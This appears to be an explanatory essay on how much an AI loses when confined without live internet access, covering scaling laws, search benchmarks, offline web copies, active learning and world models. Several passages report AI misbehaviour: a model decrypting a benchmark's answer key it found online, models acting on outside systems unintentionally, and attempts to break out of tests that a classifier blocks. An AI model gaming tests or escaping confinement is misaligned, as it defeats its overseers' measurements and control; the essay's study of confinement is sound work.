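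Developers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that the loss roughly follows a formula, or scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

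N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can predict another person's every word. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of text.

DeepMind's published constants did not fit its own results well. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data from one of DeepMind's charts and estimated new constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

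Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens but can use only half of them. With all 10 trillion (D = 10¹³), the penalty for limited text is 2085.43 / (10¹³)^0.3658, or about 0.0366. With 5 trillion, it is about 0.0472. The loss rises by 0.0106, so the model typically gives the correct next token about 1% less probability. DeepMind's original constants give a rise of 0.020, which is nearly twice as large but still small.

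A larger model can make up for this. Take a model with a trillion parameters, whose penalty for limited size is about 0.0323. To cancel the rise of 0.0106, that penalty has to fall to about 0.0217, which takes 3.1 trillion parameters. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so it grows by a factor of 3.1 × 0.5, or a little over 1.5. A developer who loses half the text can apparently buy back the same average loss for about 55% more computing. (The larger model also costs about three times as much to run afterwards.)

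Adding parameters can make up for having less text only up to a point, because increasing N affects only the second term. In this example, the two penalties originally add up to 0.069. With fewer than about 1.8 trillion tokens, the penalty for limited text alone exceeds 0.069, so no increase in the number of parameters can restore the original loss.

These are extrapolations from DeepMind's models, which had at most 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, a twentieth of the 10 trillion in the example.

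### Reading the same text again

The formula assumes that a model reads each token once, but a developer who runs out of text can let the model read it again. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with about 400 training runs. They found that a text of U tokens, read once and then R more times, is worth about as much as

U + 15.4 U (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

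tokens of fresh text. For small R, the second part is nearly equal to R × U, so the first few repetitions are almost as good as new material. Four readings are worth about 3.7 fresh texts of the same length. However often the model reads, the total never exceeds 16.4 U.

This makes halving the data look even less serious. By the formula, 5 trillion tokens used twice are worth 9.84 trillion fresh ones, and the rise in loss falls from 0.0106 to about 0.0002. Vintage models already depend on repetition. Luo and colleagues had only 54 billion tokens from before 1913 and trained TypewriterLM on them for 2.59 passes, which the formula values at about 136 billion fresh tokens. A trillion tokens of old text, used four times, would be worth 3.7 trillion. The loss would be only about 0.016 higher than with 10 trillion fresh tokens, so a large model with an early cutoff looks possible for anyone willing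 to pay for it.

A model that reads the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues looked for ways to avoid this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which studies how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. One remedy was to strengthen weight decay, which steadily pulls the model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Another remedy was to train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions, so that their individual errors partly cancel out.

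Kim and colleagues estimated that, with unlimited computing, their combined methods could reach the same loss as their baseline method with 5.17 times less data. They also trained a single model to imitate the averaged predictions of a group of models. The single model was an eighth of the group's total size and kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

The main experiments used only 200 million tokens, 50,000 times fewer than 10 trillion. Kim and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that the savings persist with more text, but the exact factor is unreliable at the size of a frontier model. A developer with plenty of computers could still plausibly do without most of a large collection of text, with little effect on average loss.

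### What an average loss leaves out

The scaling law includes the number of training tokens but not their subject matter. It predicts the same loss, about 2.10, for talkie and its modern twin because they have the same N and D. Each model may predict its own kind of text about equally well, but only the twin was trained on text about television.

The arithmetic about halving the data applies when the developer loses a random half. Random losses do little harm because most important facts appear in many places. If each page has an even chance of disappearing, a fact that appears on ten separate pages has less than one chance in a thousand of being lost, compared with one in two for a fact on a single page. Rare facts are therefore the most likely to be lost, and they also contribute least to the average.

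Confinement removes text by date or by subject, which harms a model's knowledge of the missing period or subject much more than random removal would. The law of a small country, for example, might account for one token in 100,000. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, that is 100 million tokens, or about a thousand books. If a model trained without them has a loss 3 units higher on every token of that subject, it makes the right token about 20 times less likely, but its average loss rises by only 3/100,000, or 0.00003. This is about 350 times smaller than the rise from losing half of all the data at random, yet the model may be useless to a lawyer in that country.

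More computing can't help a model learn about a subject missing from its training text unless the remaining text contains clues to it, because repetition, larger models and averaging only extract more from the text that is there.

Adding the missing text is often easy by comparison. At about four characters per token, the thousand law books take up around 400 megabytes, which operators could carry in on a memory stick. But they would first have to notice that the books were missing, and they would see almost no sign of it in the average loss.

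## A stored copy of the web against the live web

If operators can give a confined AI a searchable copy of much of the web, they don't have to guess every book it will need. The AI can look things up as questions arise, much as a connected AI does. Testing a model without search, with search of saved pages, and with search of live pages measures how much looking things up helps and how much of that help requires a connection.

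### A hard exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Developers often publish one score for the model alone and another for the model with tools, including web search. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the test, lists 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Tabbit, a website that reproduces Anthropic's release figures, lists 60.9% and 65.0% for what appears to be Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 is the general-release version of the model in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026), with extra safeguards in areas such as biology. The older scores in the table come from the developers' announcements.

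| Model | Released | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of misses fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 10.4 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (probably) | September 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

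On balance, tools fixed between a tenth and about a fifth of the questions that each model missed on its own. Better models made a bigger difference. Mythos Preview without tools did better than Opus 4.6 with them, although it came out only two months later. On this exam, then, losing the tools costs about as much as using a somewhat older model. (Mythos Preview was also a more expensive model, so its age isn't the only difference.)

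The last two rows are weak evidence that strong models hardly need the web any more. With 2,500 questions, each score has a sampling error of about one point, and two other models in Tabbit's table gained 6 and 7 points. The exam also contains mistakes. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that published evidence conflicts with 29% of the exam's official answers in chemistry and biology. A model that looks up the right answer to one of those questions is marked wrong, so the measured gain from search may shrink as scores approach the highest score possible with those mistakes.

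"With tools" also means more than search. Mythos Preview could run code, and it could use up to 3 million tokens on a question, condensing its notes every 50,000 tokens. A confined AI can have both of these abilities. If a question requires a long calculation, the model may have done better because it could run code, which doesn't require an internet connection. A cleaner test would give the model both abilities in each condition and change only whether it can search.

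Live search can also turn up a test's answers, because people post and discuss the questions online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), by Han and colleagues at Scale AI, measured this on Humanity's Last Exam and two other tests. On about 3% of questions, the AI agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. That would change an overall score by less than half a point, so this one site can explain only a small part of the gains in the table.

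Anthropic blocked Mythos Preview's access to sources known to discuss the exam. A second Claude model read every transcript, and Anthropic marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had taken it from such a source. This correction can lower the score too much, since Mythos Preview might have solved some of those questions without help.

### Simple facts and buried facts

Search helps much more on questions that need only a fact. In 2024, Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions with one undisputed answer each. GPT-4o answered about 38% of them correctly from memory, and the smaller GPT-4o mini about 9%. In March 2025, OpenAI released versions of both models with built-in web search, which scored 90% and 88% respectively.

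The larger model led by 29 points without search, but by only two with it. It had done better on this test mainly because it remembered more, which matters little once both models can read the answer. A small confined AI with a good library might therefore do better on such questions than a much larger one without a library.

SimpleQA exaggerates how often models need to look things up, because Wei and colleagues kept only questions that an OpenAI model had got wrong at least once. Newer models also recall more facts. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72% from memory on a corrected 1,000-question version of the test.

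BrowseComp (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One asks for a paper from a certain conference whose first and fourth authors had studied at two particular universities. Checking a candidate takes a few minutes, but there are thousands of candidates. When the people who wrote the questions tried to answer each other's, they solved only 29% within two hours.

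GPT-4o answered 0.6% of the questions from memory and 1.9% with browsing. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered 9.9% without browsing. Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained to browse persistently, answered 51.5%. Internet access helped GPT-4o little because it used it badly. o1 scored about five times as high from memory as GPT-4o did with a browser, but still far below Deep Research.

The question writers checked that existing models, including o1, failed on their questions, so this test also understates how well models can answer from memory. Its answers can also leak. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. Correcting for these cases and a few simpler leaks lowered its score by only about a quarter of a point.

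WebGPT hinted that internet access helps more capable systems more, but these results suggest that this depends on the question. Search helps the weaker model more when the answer is a fact on a single page, because that model had more to gain and one search is enough. When the answer requires dozens of searches, each depending on the last, search helps mainly the models that can plan them.

### Forecasting with and without the news

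No web page can contain the answer to a forecasting question, because the event hasn't happened yet. But a confined AI can still miss recent news that makes one outcome more likely.

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues measured how much news helps language models forecast. Their system writes search queries about a question, retrieves news articles, discards irrelevant ones and summarises the rest. Language models then produce several forecasts, which the system combines. They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from forecasting sites, all from after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

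The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(p − x)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes" and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The full system scored 0.179, and the combined forecast of the sites' human users scored 0.149. Without specially trained models, the system scored 0.186 with news and 0.206 without it. News therefore closed about a third of the gap between the system's score without it and the human crowd's score. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects judgment, since the system could read much of the same news as the crowd.

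Researchers usually run such tests on past questions, because waiting for new ones to resolve takes months. They have to stop the search engine from returning articles written after the event. Paleka and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that date filters don't fully solve this. Even if every article is old enough, the search engine may have ranked them using information from after the event. Suppose a minister resigns over a land deal. A search limited to the year before the resignation may put a once-obscure article about the deal at the top, because many people have clicked on it since.

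An AI can read the news without a live connection, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper used an offline news archive both to write forecasting questions and to look up background for them. Its trained model had 8 billion parameters and forecast about as well as much larger commercial models. The archive has to be recent, though. For a question about next month's election, an archive that ended last week is nearly as good as a live feed, while one that ended two years ago may not mention the candidates.

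### Searching a fixed library

BrowseComp-Plus (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how well models can answer BrowseComp's questions from a stored collection of web pages. For each question, the researchers collected pages that together establish the answer. People checked these pages, and 830 questions remained. The researchers then added misleading pages that match parts of a question but don't lead to the answer. Every model searches the same collection of about 100,000 documents.

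Because the library never changes, the researchers could also change only the search engine. They tried BM25, an old method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They also tried Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that matches texts by meaning. OpenAI had already published scores for two of the models with live browsing, on the full set of 1,266 questions.

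| Model | Live web | Fixed library, word matching | Fixed library, matching by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 49.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 55.9% | 70.1% |

Both models did about as well in the stored library as on the live web when they used the old search method, and about 15 points better when they used the new one. A good stored collection can therefore replace the live web for this kind of question.

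But Chen and colleagues built the library around the questions, so they knew it contained every answer. They also dropped questions whose evidence they couldn't confirm, and those questions may have been harder than the rest. Finding a page among 100,000 is also much easier than among billions. The operators of a confined AI rarely know its questions in advance, so they would need a far larger collection to be as likely to include the answers.

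Models also differ in how well they search the library. With word matching, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions, while Search-R1, a small open model trained to use a search engine, answered 3.9%. GPT-4.1 answered about 15% with the same search method but more than 90% when the researchers gave it the right documents, so its main problem was finding the evidence. A confined AI with a huge library could have the same trouble, and a better search program or more practice at searching would help it more than an internet connection.

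A more general library has also performed as well as Google Search or better. Lyu, Duan and colleagues built it for *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) from web text, academic papers and educational material, and it is small enough to search on one machine. Adding passages retrieved from it raised models' scores by a relative 10% (from 60 to 66, for example) on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and by a relative 19% on a set of mathematics problems.

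This library wasn't made for particular questions, so it is better evidence of what a confined AI could do than BrowseComp-Plus is. But the tests cover established knowledge, which stays the same for years and appears in many places. A stored copy would do worse on facts that change or appear in few places, such as a shop's opening hours.

### Learning to search an invented web

An AI also has to learn how to search, which takes an enormous number of training queries. Two experiments from 2025 tested whether an AI could learn this without any web pages.

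In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues at Alibaba replaced the search engine with a second language model. When the model in training sends a query, the second model writes several documents in the style of search results. A keyword in the second model's instructions determines whether these documents are useful or "noisy", meaning they look relevant but don't help. The model in training reads them, can search again, and gets a reward if its final answer is correct.

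The exercises get harder as training goes on. If training has m steps, the chance that a document is noisy at step i is

pᵢ = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × (4^(i/m) − 1)/3,

where p₀ is the chance at the start and p₁ the chance at the end. Suppose it rises from 0 to 50%. Halfway through training, 4^(1/2) is 2, so the fraction is one third and about 17% of the documents are noisy. Most of the increase therefore comes late, after the model has learned the basics.

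When tested on seven sets of factual questions with real Google results, models that had practised with a 7-billion-parameter simulator did about as well as models that had practised with Google. Models that had practised with a 14-billion-parameter simulator did better. Running the larger simulator cost about $71 in rented computing, while about 64,000 Google queries would have cost $587.

Invented pages can prepare a model for real ones because the model mostly learns from this training how to split a question into parts, write a useful query and ignore irrelevant text. None of these skills requires the documents to be true. Controlled noise may even be better practice than Google's results, whose quality varies unpredictably.

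The simulator did have outside help. Sun and colleagues trained it on records of a model using a real search engine, and during the exercises they put the correct answer in its instructions so that it could write a useful document about facts it didn't know. The questions were also fairly simple, and Wikipedia has the answers to most of them. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could practise for BrowseComp on invented pages.

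*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the second model too. A single model writes a query, writes the search results from its own memory, and then reasons about those results. Training rewards it for correct answers and for following the format. This adds no information about the world, but it can help the model recall things it would have missed by answering immediately. After training, the model could use a real search engine without further preparation.

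Fan and colleagues also found that if a model makes many attempts at a question in this way, at least one of them is often right, even on some BrowseComp questions. It is hard to tell which one, and choosing the most common answer helped only a little. A web page can show which answer is right, because it lets the model check a guess against something other than its own memory. For facts, a stored copy of the web can therefore partly fill the role that a verifier has in mathematics, though less reliably, since pages can be wrong.

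### The 2026 decisions

In October 2026, two leading developers stopped using live internet access for some of their most important work. Anthropic ended it on October 9 for all its internal evaluations, according to Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026). On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described what the company calls an "offline world". Both decisions followed cases in which models acted on outside systems in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some of these cases.

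In OpenAI's offline environment, models practise searching, browsing and using web applications on pages the company has saved and indexed. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* that all reinforcement learning on frontier models now works this way, and that most evaluations also block the live web. The isolation is incomplete because the computers that run and monitor the experiments still need some outside connections.

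The rule covers research, so customers' models can still use the live web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, makes the same distinction. It describes sandboxes (sealed-off software environments) for models in research and closer monitoring for models that staff use. OpenAI is therefore training models on a stored copy of the web and connecting them to the live web later. ZeroSearch did the same on a small scale, and its success is some reason to expect that search skills will carry over to the live web.

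Constantin's report gives no figure for how much the change has reduced the models' ability. It says that OpenAI will keep the rule until better safeguards exist, which suggests that the company would prefer live access and considers giving it up a real loss. But a company competing to build the most capable models would be unlikely to train all of them this way if it expected them to become much worse.

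The clearest statement about costs came two months before the announcement, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". That statement covers the security work as a whole, which meant strengthening isolation for any program that a model writes, removing vulnerable shared services, and reviewing each paused research project before it could resume. Many of these projects were still waiting in August, and the company's largest planned training run was on hold. A laboratory that had always trained on saved pages would have needed to do much of the same work.

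Monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20% as much as the work being monitored. But a developer would have at least as much reason to monitor a model with live internet access, so confinement doesn't cause this extra computing.

Some of the other drawbacks were temporary. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days before resuming on October 1, and according to Constantin it used hundreds of billions of tokens having its own models attack the new defences. Anthropic had also paused evaluations in the summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that during this pause Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test and ends the task. These drawbacks came from setting up confinement safely, and they are weak evidence of how capable a model will be once confined.

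Anthropic's decision will also change what test scores mean. Internal evaluations that include search now have to use saved pages, so a future score "with tools" may measure the value of a stored copy. Comparing that score with an older one from the live web would mix up progress in the model with a change in the test. But saved pages also let evaluators remove the answer key before the test begins.

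### What the copy leaves out

OpenAI also sells search over saved pages to organisations with strict rules about data. *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that offline search is not a full substitute for live search, and lists what may be missing or out of date. Operators can make up for some of these gaps more easily than others.

| Missing from the copy | Example | What operators can do |
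|---|---|---|
| Recent events | Yesterday's election result | Bring in a newer copy |
| Pages behind a login | A company's customer records | Export them as files |
| Pages whose owners block copying | A newspaper's archive | Get permission or buy the archive |
| Rarely visited pages | The minutes of a village council | Upload them, if anyone knows that they exist |
| Pages that respond to the visitor | A timetable search | Run the search for the AI, or build a working replica |

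How quickly a copy goes out of date depends on the page. Cho and Garcia-Molina worked this out for search engines in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (2000). Suppose a page changes at random moments, λ times a month on average, and the operators copy it again every T months. The share of the time for which the saved version is current is

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

With a new copy every month, a page that changes once a year is current about 96% of the time. A page that changes once a month is current 63% of the time, and one that changes every day only about 3%. Monthly copies would therefore serve an AI well for textbooks and software manuals and badly for prices. (Many changes to a page are trivial, so the AI would often still find the right fact on an outdated version.)

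OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh pages on any particular schedule, and its search results may not show when it saved a page. A missing date can do more harm than the delay itself, because an AI that knows a price is six months old can allow for inflation or ask for a newer one.

A stored copy can also include pages that the live web has lost. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer available ten years later. An AI with an old archive could still read those pages, though a connected AI can usually visit public archives too.

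Pages generated from a user's input are the hardest to save because they don't exist until someone requests them. A route planner that covers 10,000 towns can give directions for about 50 million pairs of towns, and the answers may change with the traffic. A program that copies websites will save the empty search form and perhaps a few results. An AI with only that copy can read about the route planner but can't use it to plan a route.

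Operators can give a confined AI working copies of some of these sites by copying the software that runs them. For *WebArena* (2023), Zhou, Xu and colleagues built offline versions of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing web content. An AI can fill in forms, place orders and post messages there, and the sites react as real ones would. The best agent they tested, which used GPT-4, completed 14% of the 812 tasks, compared with 78% for people. The agent was clearly limited more by its own skill than by the lack of the live web.

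A replica contains only the data its builders put in. An AI can learn how to place an order by practising in a copy of an online shop, but it can't learn whether the real shop has the item in stock today. To find that out, it would have to send a request to the real shop.

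## Experiments and questions of the AI's own choosing

An AI with internet access can ask a shop what it has in stock, which is a very small experiment. The AI picks the question, and nobody needs to have written down the answer beforehand. A confined AI has to rely on questions other people have already asked, or get its operators to ask new ones. How much this slows its learning depends on the problem.

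### Ten questions or a thousand examples

Suppose a program has gone through 1,000 versions, and the latest one crashes when it opens a certain file. One version introduced the fault, and every later version has it. An AI that can run any version it likes starts by testing version 500. If that version crashes, the fault appeared in the first 500 versions, and if not, it appeared in the last 500. Each test halves the number of candidates, so ten tests are enough to find the version that introduced the fault, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

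Now suppose the AI can't run anything and must rely on users of randomly chosen versions to report whether theirs crashed. After n reports, the average number of remaining candidates is about 2,000/(n + 2), which is 167 after ten reports and 20 after 100. By then, the AI can already predict 98% of new reports. To be certain, it needs reports on both the last sound version and the first faulty one, which takes 1,500 reports on average.

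Researchers call the first method active learning and the second passive learning. According to Burr Settles's 2010 survey of active learning, a passive learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε to locate a threshold to within an error ε, while an active learner needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). Ten times the precision therefore requires ten times as many examples for the passive learner, but only three or four more questions for the active learner.

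Choosing the questions doesn't always help this much. If the fault had affected only one version, each test would rule out only one candidate. The active learner would then need about 500 tests on average, and the passive one about 1,000 reports.

Choosing experiments also doesn't matter if the record is complete. If someone has already run all 1,000 versions and saved the results, a confined AI can look up the ten it wants. It can also run the tests itself if it has the program. But it could not find the threshold if that were the dose at which a new drug becomes toxic, because nobody has measured that dose and no computer available to the AI can measure it.

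Its operators could run the tests for it, but then the number of trips matters as well as the number of questions. With one question per trip, the AI needs ten trips. With three trips, it needs 27 questions, nine evenly spaced ones per trip, because each batch divides the remaining candidates by ten. With two trips it needs 62 questions, and with one trip it needs 999. So a confined AI can make up for slow communication by asking more questions at once, unless it gets very few trips.

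### Which way the influence runs

Even unlimited examples may not be enough to settle a question of cause and effect. Suppose a factory's records show that a pump runs hot on half of all days and vibrates on half of all days, and that on 90% of days it does both or neither. Heat might cause the vibration, or the reverse. Both explanations predict the same records, so another million days of them wouldn't show which is right.

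An experiment would. If someone heats the pump on randomly chosen days and heat causes vibration, the pump will vibrate on 90% of the heated days. If vibration causes heat, it will vibrate on only 50% of them, as usual. (A hidden common cause, such as a worn bearing, also predicts 50%. Ruling that out takes a second experiment, in which someone shakes the pump.)

Records do sometimes show which way causation runs. For example, a warning light might come on when either a pump or a fan fails, where the two failures are unrelated. In the records, the light would be correlated with each failure, but the failures wouldn't be correlated with each other. If the light caused the failures, they would tend to happen together. So if there are no hidden causes, the light must be the effect.

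This kind of clue is missing when every variable is directly linked to every other. Ten such variables have about 3.6 million possible causal orders, all of which fit the observations equally well. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) shows that finding the correct order takes only four experiments.

The method is easiest to see with eight variables, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and the third for the third. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other free to respond. All three experiments randomise variable 111, so none of them shows how it responds to the others. A fourth round, in which the experimenter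 only observes, shows which variables it is linked to.

In general, log₂ N + 1 experiments, with the logarithm rounded down, are enough for N variables, and in the worst case no fewer will do. For 1,000 variables that is ten experiments. If the experimenter can randomise at most four variables at a time, the number rises to 499, and with one at a time it is 999.

The theorem assumes that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases the experimenter sees. It also assumes that each experiment is large enough to show exactly which variables are statistically independent, so ten experiments might require many thousands of trials. A living cell violates several of these conditions. But the theorem still shows why a few interventions can reveal more than any amount of observation.

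A stored copy of the web is much better than the pump's records, though, because it includes results from medical trials and engineering tests. A confined AI is at a disadvantage mainly where the experiment is untried or unpublished.

### The case that an AI must act to keep up

The best-known argument that an AI kept from acting will fall behind is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, was responding to the proposal that developers build only "Tool AIs", which calculate answers and leave people to act on them. Gwern expects Tool AIs to lose to "Agent AIs", which act for themselves.

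If a human check takes half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of that process. A confined AI that waits for its operators to carry out each step is limited in the same way.

Agents also learn better, which bears more directly on ability. In Gwern's example, a data set of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, because a grip takes a long series of precise movements. An agent can try its best guess, see how it fails, and try a better one. Records of skilled people hardly ever show what happens after the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. A model that learns only from these records may behave bizarrely once it reaches a situation they don't cover.

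Gwern also offers a proof, described in the essay as trivial. An agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data and time to learn when acting is worthwhile. Even then, it doesn't establish how large the advantage is, which is what matters for confinement.

Most of the actions Gwern lists don't require an outside connection. They include deciding which part of an input to examine, how long to think, which examples to train on next, and how to design a better neural network. The list also includes AlphaGo's games against itself. A confined AI can do all of this, so it can still be an agent in Gwern's sense. Confinement rules out only the last item on the list, experiments in the outside world.

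Nine years later, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) made a similar case for the whole field. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" (quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*). They think future agents will learn mostly from data the agents generate by interacting with an environment. Such data can keep improving as the agent improves, unlike a fixed library. They predict that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

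Sutton said in a lecture that experience is the data someone gets by interacting with the world, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. But one of the main examples in Silver and Sutton's paper took place inside a computer. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. If that counts as experience, a confined AI can have an enormous amount of it. Silver and Sutton's argument counts against confinement only where the environment that matters is outside and the AI has no good simulation of it.

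One objection to both arguments is that language models have gained most of their ability from predicting fixed text. A critic of Gwern's essay estimated that this pretraining took 99.9% of the computing that went into models like GPT-3.5, and the rest went into making them useful. Developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, so the figure is out of date. But nobody has built a strong general-purpose model by reinforcement learning alone, and pretraining doesn't need an internet connection.

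An AI also benefits from experience only if it can learn from it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test in which models play a complicated board game several times, and concluded that they struggled to improve with practice. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to get substantially better over ten games. Earlier models would have gained little from more chances to experiment while in use. Newer models lose more when confinement removes those chances, but they also gain more from whatever they can practise on inside.

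### Learning to experiment from other people's records

If an AI could learn to experiment only by experimenting, training it on a stored copy would not teach it the skill. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an AI can learn it passively in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023).

One experiment used small artificial systems of five variables, with a new set of causal links each time. An expert program first changed the variables one by one to see what happened, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. A neural network learned to imitate recordings of this program and never changed any variables itself during training. In all the recordings, one variable, D, had no influence on another, E, though the two were sometimes correlated.

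Lampinen and colleagues then gave the network new systems in which D was the best way to raise E. The network ran its own experiments, found the link and used it. A network that had only memorised which variables matter would have ignored D, so this one had learned a general procedure for finding causes and could apply it to a cause whose effects it had never seen.

The recordings included interventions and their results, so they were much richer than the pump's records. The network also had to intervene in the new systems to discover how they worked. A confined AI could therefore learn to experiment well during training and still not know the results of experiments it hasn't run.

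Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) went further in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They wanted their AI, Dreamer 4, to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A player has to collect wood, make tools, find iron, make better tools and then dig deep underground. An earlier version of Dreamer had learned to get diamonds by playing the game. Dreamer 4 learned from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing and didn't play the game itself until its final test.

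It used the recordings to build a "world model", a neural network that predicts the next video frame from the earlier frames and the player's action. It then practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions. In the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and got a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds from recordings alone.

Dreamer 4's data had two advantages. It included the players' actions, so it recorded interventions, and some of the players had found diamonds. But the world model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well when only 100 hours of the data included actions and the rest was plain video. This is encouraging for a confined AI, because the web has a great deal of video but very few records of exactly what the people in it were doing with their hands.

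A world model is reliable only for situations that resemble its training data. If no player had ever poured water on lava, Dreamer 4 could have predicted the result but could not have checked its prediction. Minecraft's rules also stay the same, and thousands of hours of play cover most of them, whereas laboratory science largely studies cases that nobody has recorded yet.

### Could an AI design nanotechnology without a laboratory?

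People have argued for years about whether a superintelligence could design molecular machines by thought alone. In one long forum exchange, the sceptic was someone who runs a company trying to build them.

The sceptic's main argument was about computing. Chemists can't calculate exactly how a large group of atoms will behave, so they use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, takes time proportional to about the cube of the number of atoms. The sceptic complained that it leaves out van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between molecules that many designs for molecular machines depend on. This is a little unfair, because chemists can correct for these forces, though only approximately. One of the standard accurate methods takes time proportional to the seventh power of the number of atoms, so going from 10 atoms to 1,000 multiplies the work by 10¹⁴, compared with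 a million for density functional theory.

The sceptic also gave examples of failed approximations. Atoms on the surfaces of silicon and gold rearrange in ways that methods that use little compute don't predict. Some simulations of how to build diamond-like structures gave very precise answers, but the reactions didn't work in the laboratory. An AI without a laboratory might not find out that its approximation had left out something important. It could compare its predictions with published results, but many of those are wrong, and it would have no independent way to tell which.

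A commenter on the other side replied with a thought experiment about 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers, who have perfect memories, a billion years to think and a total of 10³⁰ computer operations, but no interesting experiments. The commenter gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology. Another optimist pointed out that the AI needs only one design that works, so it could use only molecules whose behaviour it can calculate reliably. It could also build tests into the design and include several alternatives for people to try at the same time, so that it doesn't have to wait for each result before planning the next step.

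The behaviour of molecules follows from equations in every textbook on quantum mechanics, so a confined AI has the information it needs to predict that behaviour but lacks a fast enough way to extract it. The sceptic thought that the team would have no chance at all, and compared its task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. The comparison fails because the number of fingers can't be worked out from anything in the box. Greater intelligence could help with predicting molecules, for example by finding better approximations and checking them against slow, accurate calculations on small molecules. Chemists already train neural networks this way, and the sceptic mentioned one that had learned from crystals and then worked well on liquids and gases.

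But the sceptic seems right that this makes it risky to design something by thought alone. Accurate calculations on ten atoms can't show whether an approximation still holds for a machine of 100,000 atoms, where some new effect may dominate, but an afternoon in a laboratory might. The optimists' best reply is that the AI could choose a design within the range where the approximation is reliable. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether that range includes anything useful. The 40% is a guess about a billion years of work by 10,000 people, so it is hard to conclude from it that a realistic AI could succeed in a month.

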